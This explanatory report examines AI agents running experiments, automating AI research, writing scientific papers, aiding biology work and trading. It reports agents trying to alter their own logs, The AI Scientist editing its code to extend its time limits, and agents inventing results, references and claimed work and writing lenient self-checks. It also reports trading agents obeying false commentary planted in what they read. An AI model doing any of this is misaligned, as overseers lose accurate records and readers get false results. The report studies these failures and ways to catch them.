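A log of an agent's actions can't prevent them, but it lets people notice a problem and undo some of the harm. The agent must not be able to change the log. In the Hugging Face incident, agents looked for ways to alter their transcripts, and METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated misrepresented the agent's actions in places, though only on a small scale. For the invoice agent, the bank's list of payments would be a better record than the agent's account of what it paid.

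Someone also has to read the logs and be able to stop the agents. OpenAI had evidence in May that its agents were communicating, two months before the attack. An alarm that paused every agent at the first sign of contact between sandboxes might have prevented the attack, though it would have interrupted some tests.

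## Will AI systems increasingly run their own experiments?

AI systems will very probably run more and more of their own experiments, mainly ones done on a computer, with results a program can check. They already run many such experiments at the companies that develop them. It is much less certain that they will soon decide what is worth investigating, or greatly speed up research that has to wait for cells to grow.

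An experiment here means any test with an unknown result, such as training a small model with one setting changed or mixing two chemicals.

### The argument and its four premises

The argument for self-run experiments has four premises:

1. Tools improve results enough to be worth their cost.
2. Experiments supply data that existing text lacks.
3. A developer can run many copies of the same model at once.
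4. Programs can check some results automatically.

If all four are true, a company that lets agents run experiments can learn more without hiring proportionally more researchers, and its competitors have a reason to do the same.

The first premise is true of only some tasks. Claude's script recovered QuEra's laser in seconds, but most of the trading agents did worse than an index fund despite their tools.

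The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Rich Sutton argued for the second premise in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that developers are running out of good new human text, and that a model can't get far beyond what people know by imitating them. They said agents should learn mainly from the results of their actions, with rewards based on measurements instead of a person's opinion of the answer. One of their examples was Google's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

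AlphaProof could learn this way because each check took little time and money. An agent testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years would have to wait ten years for each result. It could test the drug on a million simulated patients instead, but the results would mostly reflect the assumptions built into the simulator.

Parallel copies help most when the experiments don't depend on each other. A hundred copies can test a hundred temperatures at once. But if each round takes a week and depends on the results of the last, ten rounds take ten weeks, however many copies there are. GPT-5 and Ginkgo, for example, tested 29,527 recipes over six months, but in only six rounds.

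The fields differ most clearly on the fourth premise. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedical research, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. The argument is therefore strong for software and mathematics and weaker for medicine.

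### A forecast from 2023

In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt forecast what large language models would be like in 2030. He extended past trends in computing power, data and speed because he thought guesses based on what "feels reasonable" had repeatedly been too low.

He expected the 2030 model to be better than people at coding, hacking and mathematics. The computing power used to train it could also run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work, with a likely range of 400,000 to 10 million years. If each copy worked five times as fast as a person, they would finish in 2.4 months. He predicted that in machine learning the model would run experiments and write up the results by itself, while graduate students and scientists gave direction and judged what it found.

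Steinhardt named three obstacles to using all this labour:

- **Skill profile.** The model would be very good at some tasks and worse than people at others.
- **Experiment cost.** It would still have to collect data from the world, which takes time and money.
- **Autonomy.** He guessed that it could do several days' worth of human work before someone had to reset or redirect it.

By late 2026, autonomy had improved faster than he expected, at least on well-specified programming tasks. According to METR's tests, the best models can finish some week-long tasks, more than three years earlier than he predicted.

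AI systems' skills are about as uneven as he predicted. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that the company's system Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished research problems in mathematics within a week. But recent models designed no useful tests for METR.

The number of copies is still far below his forecast of 1.8 million, though he was estimating what the hardware would allow, not what companies would choose to run. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, one-sixtieth of his figure.

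The time experiments take has changed least. Faster models don't make a cell culture grow faster, and Steinhardt already expected the biggest effects where data could be collected quickly.

### What happens in AI research

AI research suits agents unusually well because most of its experiments are programs. An agent can change the training code, run it and read the score without touching any equipment.

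In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented The AI Scientist, an early attempt to automate the whole research process. It proposed ideas in machine learning, wrote and ran the code, and produced papers for about $15 each. When some of its experiments ran past their time limit, it tried to edit its own code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The system is outdated by 2026 standards, but the episode shows why the harness has to keep such limits where an agent can't edit them.

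In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

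These figures measure how much the agents ran, not what they achieved. An agent that spends eight hours on a wrong idea still adds eight hours to the total. A more informative sign is that attendance fell at the office hours several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

Between January and July, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. They also set the research priorities, judged the results and decided which systems to scale up. OpenAI's claim is plausible on its own definition, but this kind of intern needs human supervision. The company's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028, which would also work under human supervision.

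Anthropic measures the share of its AI research that Claude does, using a scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale as running from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

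Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. (The Business Times reports the starting figure as 1% in March.) More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so people were still directing Claude closely on most of it. None of the measured work reached AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal messages and other documents, so outsiders can't easily check the 26%. Claude's share can also rise without Claude replacing any human work. If people led 100 tasks and Claude led 35 others that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude would lead 26% of the total.

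In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do research that experts accept. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on questions from unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting studies. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

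Two case studies are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may judge work on their own topic harshly. But this test measures whether AI can do research more directly than a count of agent hours does. It also fits OpenAI's account, in which agents do the programming and people judge the results.

### Has AI research become faster?

In November, METR independently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, after spending about eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier pace since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to people.

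METR had much better access than most outsiders, but readers have to take a lot on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its case. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

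The estimate may also exaggerate the improvement, because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Still, the study is the best public evidence that AI use has made AI research faster overall, which a count of agent hours can't show.

### Why ten times faster can mean twice as fast

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 60 days of computer work and 40 days in a laboratory. Agents make the computer work ten times faster, so it takes 6 days. The project now takes 46 days, which is about 2.2 times faster. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

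1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Change | Computer work | Laboratory work | Total | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 40 days | 100 days | 1 |
| Computer work 10 times faster | 6 days | 40 days | 46 days | 2.2 times |
| Computer work 100 times faster | 0.6 days | 40 days | 40.6 days | 2.5 times |
| Computer work 10 times faster, laboratory 2 times faster | 6 days | 20 days | 26 days | 3.8 times |

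Once agents have made the computing ten times faster, another tenfold gain saves less than six days, while doubling the speed of the laboratory work saves 20 days.

The same arithmetic may explain a puzzle in METR's study. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, yet the company's progress only about doubled. Both figures could be right if roughly half the work became 12 times faster and the rest didn't change. The employees may also have overestimated their speedup.

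Human attention is one of the limits on how fast work gets done at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the constraint. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents there spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer a question or make a decision. Setting up and supervising agents grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. An idle agent wastes little if its user is busy with five others, but a user who can't keep up with five agents won't get more done by adding a sixth.

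### Not enough chips

Computing power is another limit, even though the experiments in AI research are programs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. If agents propose ten times as many experiments and the company has the same number of chips, most of the experiments have to wait.

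OpenAI appears to have had such a queue in August. After new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, those models' share of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59% within a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers apparently had plenty of other uses for it.

How much this limits automated research depends on whether clever planning can replace experiments. For example, an agent might stop a failing run early or get the same answer from a smaller model. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure this substitution from past data was inconclusive. They suggest an experiment in which a company randomly gives some teams more researchers and others more computing power, but acknowledge it would be expensive.

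### More ideas than anyone can test

In most sciences, agents can now generate ideas quickly, but testing them is still slow. If an agent produces 1,000 plausible hypotheses in a day and a laboratory can test ten a day, the first day's output keeps the laboratory busy for 100 days. Producing more hypotheses then helps only if the agent also gets better at choosing which ones to test.

In an encouraging example from Google DeepMind, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two, and the company's Co-Scientist agent picked three. The laboratory still had to test all five on living human liver cells. Neither of his drugs helped, but two of the agent's did. With only five drugs, luck could explain the difference, and the example comes from the agent's developer.

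Even in mathematics, AI systems may produce results faster than people can review them, a risk that Thang Luong of Google DeepMind calls "proof indigestion". The proof assistant Lean can check a formal proof, but someone still has to decide whether the theorem matters.

Automated laboratories relieve part of the problem. Google DeepMind, which is investing in them, notes that they suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and can't speed up chemical reactions. Regulation adds delays. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, expects any drug approved by 2030 to have already been in development when the report was published. It predicts proportionally less progress in physical research than in research done at a desk.

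### Can simulators replace the slow tests?

Agents can ease the laboratory problem by running most tests in a simulator and saving the laboratory for the best candidates. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 molecules work as a drug, and that a simulator passes 90% of those 10 and 5% of the rest. The laboratory then has to test about 59 molecules instead of 1,000: 9 that work and about 50 that don't. It misses only one that works.

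This is a large saving, and it would considerably shorten the laboratory's 40 days in the earlier example. But only about 15% of the molecules that passed the simulator work, so they still need the final test.

Researchers can learn the two error rates only by testing some molecules in the laboratory, including some that the simulator rejected. If agents move to a new kind of molecule, the old error rates may no longer apply. A search for the highest simulated score would also tend to pick molecules whose scores are too high because of flaws in the simulator.

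Simulators can replace many physical tests where researchers have already compared the simulators' results with experiments, as in much of engineering, but far fewer in a field such as ageing, where nobody knows the governing equations.

### Can agents choose worthwhile questions?

Choosing what to study may be the hardest part of research to automate, because no program can score the choice. A program can test a sorting algorithm in seconds, but it can take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking, so an agent gets few results to learn from.

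At OpenAI, agents now do more of every kind of research work, but high-level planning makes up very little of their output. This could mean agents are bad at planning, or that researchers prefer to do it themselves.

Some evidence suggests that agents are improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. They also cite a study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. However, deciding what to try next within a project is easier than deciding which project to start, and an idea can impress reviewers but fail when someone tests it.

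People may also want to keep choosing what to research, even if agents become good at it. Whether a laboratory should work on malaria or baldness depends on what people value, which can't be settled by experiment.

### Could the process feed on itself?

If AI speeds up AI research, the next model will be better at research and may speed it up further. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, work out when this loop would be strong enough to keep accelerating without any more human researchers or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

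a × b × c > 1

where a is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train an equally capable model. The factor b is how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, adds to research effort. The factor c is how many index points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency increases about 2.7-fold.

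They estimate that efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year, so a is about 1. They put c at about 6.5. The loop would then sustain itself if b exceeded 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each index point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise research productivity by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

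For the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive with Claude. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear, and

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

This gives about 9% per point, below the threshold. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the true figure is probably even lower. But the figure seems to be rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

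The threshold is much less certain than the calculation suggests. The tripling of efficiency is an estimate for only the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency across the whole process grows tenfold each year. With that number, a rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the current 9% would exceed it. Other changes would raise the threshold. For example, if research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort achieves less, and the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

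METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has almost doubled doesn't settle the question, because the company's computing power was growing too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows with a separate model that progress can be fast without amplifying itself, and that self-amplification can start before anyone sees an acceleration. As an illustration, suppose each improvement leads to another one 80% as large in the next round. The total comes to

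1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

times the first improvement, and then progress from that source runs out. If each improvement led to one 110% as large, the total would keep growing. In the first few rounds, the two cases could be hard to tell apart.

Bottlenecks can also stop an acceleration after it has begun. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and agents can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needed no computing power, training would still need half the original amount, so efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", and think rapid progress is more likely in easily checked work such as programming and mathematics than across the whole economy.

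Some of these limits could ease as better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. But politics could tighten them, since local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Better data would narrow the uncertainty. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking measures including the share of a company's research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, rather than staff. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend running agents for their own research.

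## What can go wrong when AI systems do science with tools?

AI systems that do science with tools can report false results that look well supported, and they can make it easier for people to misuse biology or chemistry. The evidence is much better for false results, because researchers can compare an agent's paper with its code and logs. The evidence on misuse comes mainly from computer-based tests and one laboratory trial with novices.

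### How a false result gets into a paper

Suppose an agent trains a program to predict which solar panels will fail, then writes a paper reporting 90% accuracy. The agent may have invented the figure because the training run crashed. It may have trained 20 versions and reported only the best, which overstates the accuracy because the top score is partly luck. It may have used the final test data while developing the program, so the test no longer measures how well the program would do on new panels. Or the figure may be correct for the code the agent ran, but the paper describes a different method.

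Two of these faults can arise without any step that looks like cheating. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research from idea to paper. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have learned the answers from the internet. Both systems chose which experiments to report using an internal score that included the test results, although neither trained on the test data. They therefore favoured versions that did well on the test even when their earlier results were weak. Both also sometimes made up their own practice data, or used only part of the data supplied, without mentioning it in the papers they wrote.

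These systems are old, but the selection problem came from how they picked experiments, so a better model in the same harness could repeat it.

### What audits found in 2026

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers with little guidance. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited 96 agent-made projects, each with a report and its code. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) set the hardest test. It asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nine agents each attempted 15 of these follow-ups, with no time limit.

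| Audit | Sample | Error rate | How the errors were found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 117 papers by three agents | Paper did not match the code or results in 5%, 31% or 77% of cases, depending on the agent | Two researchers compared each paper with its files |
| Shen and colleagues | 96 projects | 28 (29%) had at least one mismatch between report and code | Claude models suggested problems and three researchers checked them |
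| Lee and colleagues | 135 papers by nine agents | 114 (84%) failed an integrity check | GPT-6 Astra judged each paper four times |

The rates can't be compared directly. Lee and colleagues failed a paper if it broke a single integrity rule, and their tasks were harder. Shen and colleagues started with 188 projects but dropped 92 because data, code or reports were missing, and the dropped projects may have been better or worse than the rest.

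Both audits that compare agents found large differences between them. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the 5% is for Codex with GPT-5.4, the 31% for Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and the 77% for Kimi Code with K2.5. References that didn't exist or had wrong details appeared in 8%, 36% and 72% of their papers, respectively. Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported comparisons it had never run. Codex's reporting was more honest, but 41% of its papers had too few experiments to show much.

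Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 follow-up papers passed the integrity check, as did 6 of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the other six agents' papers passed. Across all 135 papers, the most common faults were a mismatch between paper and code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the records (85) and claims of work that the agent had not done (68). In 23 papers, the agent had used held-out data during development. None of the 135 met all the conditions the scientists had set.

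Because Astra was both the judge and one of the agents under test, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again. Claude passed 12 and Astra passed 6, so the 84% failure rate clearly depends on the judge. Claude also rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest, so favouritism probably doesn't fully explain Astra's ranking.

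Agents can miss these errors because the checks they write are too lenient. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments at two settings, but its launch program left out four of them. The model then wrote a completion check based on the launch list instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 agent runs and found checks that were too lenient in 58. Neither the hours nor the number of steps in a run predicted how well a given agent's papers did.

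### Are the wrong numbers invented?

Most of the unsupported results seem to be real numbers in the wrong place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of the follow-up papers by hand and found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate. The other six weren't in the files at all, though an agent may have calculated some of them without saving them. After adjusting for how they chose the numbers, the group estimated that 81% of unsupported results were misplaced.

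That share may be too high. Agents leave so many numbers in their files that almost any value will match something. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered reported numbers so that they were certainly wrong, 88% still matched an entry. An invented number would therefore often count as a misplaced one. In one case, a paper's reported multiplier of 1.57 matched a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds, which looks more like coincidence than a copying mistake.

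The result is just as wrong for a reader either way, but the finding rules out the obvious check, which is to search the files for each reported number. In the hand-checked samples, that check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

### Do logs, plans and replication help?

On present evidence, full run logs help the most in finding methodological faults in AI-written research. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for such faults. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when given only the paper, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. The researchers recommend that journals and conferences require both logs and code for research that AI systems conduct on their own.

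Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote an ordinary program that traces the numbers in a paper to their source. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the results files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct. However, it certified only about a quarter of all the results, and most of the others were also correct, so a failure to certify a number doesn't show that the number is false. A language model given the same evidence recognized far more of the correct numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the program. In the final comparison, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were correct.

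Automatic checks also raise false alarms. Shen and colleagues built ReAgent, a system that reads the code and then reruns the experiments. Judging from its published accuracy figures, it flagged 39 of the 96 projects for mismatched code, but 16 of those were clean. A journal that rejected every flagged paper would reject a lot of honest work.

A second remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their question and planned analysis before they see the results. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that the method doesn't transfer easily to studies that use a language model for the analysis. A researcher could try dozens of prompts on existing data in an afternoon and then register the best one. The paper proposes registering the analysis for a model that isn't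 out yet, so nobody can try prompts on it first.

Agents also need outside enforcement to stick to a plan. Lee and colleagues told their agents all the rules in advance and asked for records such as a dated plan written before the final tests, but 128 of the 135 submissions had missing or inadequate files. A harness could enforce this requirement by storing the plan where the agent can't edit it and blocking the final tests until the plan exists.

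Replication is the oldest remedy, but rerunning an agent's code is only a weak form of it. Of the 96 projects, 33 produced their reported numbers again, but in eight of those the code did something different from what the report claimed, and the rerun repeated the fault. (Many of the other 63 failed for practical reasons such as missing data, which doesn't make their results false.) Rerunning would also repeat a silent simulator error. An independent team that writes its own code, or repeats the measurement with its own samples, has a much better chance of catching such faults, though none of these audits measured how many it would catch.

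### More papers than reviewers can check

Writing a paper with an agent is far cheaper than having people check it. Zhang and colleagues paid about $9 in total for each paper, which took an agent 4 to 13 hours. If 2,000 researchers each sent five such papers to a conference, and each paper needed three four-hour reviews, the researchers would spend $90,000 on computing and the reviewers would work 120,000 hours.

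Luo and colleagues warn that dishonest researchers now have an incentive to flood journals with AI-written papers under their own names. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes blind peer review, which would have to screen these papers, as already overstretched and partly a matter of chance.

AI reviewers could take on some of the work, but a reviewer that sees only the manuscript tends to overrate papers. Zhang and colleagues used one such reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. Human submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, averaged 5.42. When other AI reviewers could also see the code and logs, the average for Claude Code's papers fell by 0.85 points. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

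The manuscript-only reviewer also judged human-written papers poorly. The researchers inferred from its reviews that it would have accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR accepted and 52% of those that ICLR rejected.

A more promising arrangement is for journals to require code and logs, run automatic checks first and send doubtful cases to people. The checks are quick enough to be practical, since the AI judge in the follow-up study needed about 28 minutes per submission, while the agents had taken about 14 hours. Large files are a bigger problem, and were the main reason Alfaqeeh and colleagues' number-tracing program couldn't process 33 of the 135 submissions.

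### Could agents make biological or chemical misuse easier?

Specialist software can predict how molecules behave and help design new ones, including medicines. Users have to pick a suitable program, prepare the input files, choose sensible settings and interpret the output. An agent can do much of this, as tests with the underground-flow simulator GEOS showed. The same help could lower the skill needed to misuse biological or chemical software.

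*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) points out that most biosecurity tests of language models measure what the models know, not how well they operate such software. A knowledge test can overrate a model that describes a program perfectly but fails to run it, or underrate one that scores poorly on facts it could look up.

A good computer design is still only a prediction. Someone has to obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, keep samples uncontaminated and test whether the product behaves as predicted. Much of this depends on practical skill that people learn by doing. A novice would also struggle to notice when an agent has run the software wrongly. Automated laboratories could make these steps less of a barrier, although people still had to supply the materials in the experiments by Ginkgo and the AutoDNA team.

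### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on the physical steps comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked on five tasks that together modelled a biological workflow with potential for misuse. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques.

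The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

The result is very uncertain because there were so few successes, so it doesn't show that the models made no difference. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

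Other measurements suggest that the models helped a little. The group with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with models (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose that analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what a person's hands should be doing.

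The trial was easier than real misuse in that the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. But it understates what is possible now, because the participants chatted with models from mid-2025, had only four hours of training in how to use them, and didn't have agents that could operate design software or laboratory robots. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. By late 2026, it is most useful as a baseline for a new trial.

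### What do tests of newer systems show?

Models help novices much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, though they were still wrong most of the time. On one test with long answers, novices with and without models scored about the same.

The need for practical skill probably explains part of the gap between this result and that of the laboratory trial. But the two studies also used different tasks and measures of success, and the laboratory trial was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit.

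Agents working alone have done better. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three computer-based tasks that need both biology and programming, some of them with potential for misuse. Every agent beat the median expert on all three. They did best where published methods existed and worse where the task needed new reasoning. These results weaken the assumption that such work requires an experienced biologist, though they don't show that the agents are experts in the field.

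Developers also assess their own models against ability thresholds that call for stronger protection. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that intend harm. This doesn't conflict with the trial of novices, because a skilled team has the laboratory experience that beginners lack and can make more use of a model's advice. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, though this was the company's judgement of its own product.

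### Which safeguards are available?

Companies that make DNA to order can screen each request by comparing the sequence with known dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. Because the screening happens when a design is about to be made into physical DNA, it works no matter which AI system the customer used. It depends on suppliers taking part and on the screening keeping up with new designs, so it shouldn't be the only protection.

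Tiered access works at an earlier stage, by giving the public a model that refuses dangerous requests and giving fuller access to researchers who prove their identity and purpose. Developers of design software can likewise require an application to use its riskiest functions. This works for software that runs on a company's own servers, but a developer can't easily take back a program once people have downloaded it.

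An instrument driver that already enforces a temperature limit could also block certain operations until a named person approves them. But an instrument has data only on temperatures, volumes and speeds, so it can prevent an accident more easily than it can detect what an experiment is for.

### Should safeguards come before autonomy?

*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should put safety ahead of making scientific agents more capable. It proposes training and licences for users, regular audits of usage logs, models that recognize risks, and oversight of how agents use tools. The main reason it gives is that monitoring an agent becomes harder as its abilities approach or exceed those of the people watching it. Even without a malicious user, an agent with a harmless goal could make a hazardous by-product because it failed to account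 for the risk. Restarting the program wouldn't undo the harm, which is a good reason to put safeguards in place first.

The opposing argument is that restrictions fall mostly on people doing useful work. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million biology requests are dangerous, and that a filter catches 99 of them but blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would block about 100,000 harmless requests, or roughly 1,000 for every dangerous one it caught. Some would come from people developing vaccines or studying the diseases the filter is meant to guard against. Licences and applications are also a greater burden for a small laboratory than for a large company with a legal department.

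Tiered access reduces this problem, because a verified vaccine researcher doesn't face the same filter as an anonymous user. Whether an agent should wait for approval also depends on what it is about to do. Waiting to rerun a simulation of a common enzyme would waste time and protect nobody, but a day's delay is worthwhile if it lets a chemist check a plan to make a substance that nobody has made before. The hardest cases are computer designs that could be misused, where the agent produces only information and no instrument or supplier is involved yet. Only the developers of the model and the design software can intervene at that point, and they have to decide without knowing what the user will do next.

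## What can go wrong when AI agents act in financial markets?

AI agents that trade can make the same mistake at the same time, sell on a fake news story, or settle into habits that take money from other investors. Researchers have produced all of these failures in simulated markets. Evidence from real markets is limited, partly because financial firms still give few agents broad freedom to act.

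### Why many agents can share one error

A market price can be fairly accurate even if most traders are not, because overestimates of a share's value partly cancel out underestimates. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this depends on traders' errors being independent. Agents that run on the same model, or on models with similar training data, may make the same errors.

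Suppose N agents estimate what a share is worth. Their errors average zero, each error has variance s², and the errors of any two agents have correlation r. The variance of the group's average error is then

s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

Averaging the estimates of 100 agents reduces the error variance from s² for a single agent to 0.01s² if their errors are independent (r = 0). If the correlation r between their errors is 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.505s², and adding more agents can't bring it below 0.5s². If a typical agent is off by $10 a share, the average of 100 agents is typically off by $1 when their errors are independent and by about $7 when r = 0.5.

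In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) looked for such a correlation among seven language models. They gave each model 64 trading scenarios with different price gaps (the difference between the price and the share's fair value), trends, volatility and analysts' views. They then removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained, and compared what was left. The variance of this remainder was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over more models could not bring it below 0.010, about half as much, which is close to the example with r = 0.5.

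The remainders were more alike for pairs of more capable models, while having the same developer made no significant difference. Using models from several companies may therefore protect a market less than expected. But seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests. The remainder is also only partly error. Two good models may both react sensibly to the same trend, while a weak model may match no other model because its answers are more random.

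### More accurate prices, until the commentary is false

Ross and colleagues also let agents trade in a simulated market for a single share, alongside programs that bought and sold at random. Over 100 rounds, the share's fair value jumped from $100 to $120 and then fell to $90. The more random traders they replaced with agents, the closer the price stayed to fair value. In markets with only agents, the price still differed from fair value by about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet did worst because it placed the smallest orders when the price was wrong.

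The agents had an easier job than real traders, who have to estimate fair value from company accounts and news. The simulator gave the agents a rough signal of that value.

The benefit reversed when all the agents read the same false commentary. In every round, they read eight comments claiming that the fair-value signal was 25% to 30% too high and that they should use a lower estimate. If the signal was $120 and the price was $100, an agent that took off 25% would arrive at $90 and sell when it should have bought. With only agents in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price towards fair value, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

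This test was extreme because every agent read the same false claims in every round, and at full participation there was nobody else to trade against them. The comments also told the agents what to do, so the result partly measures how readily they follow instructions in what they read. It doesn't establish that better models make markets riskier, because that claim rests on the comparison of model pairs. The market simulation covered only three models, with three runs for each condition.

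### A crash from one fake headline

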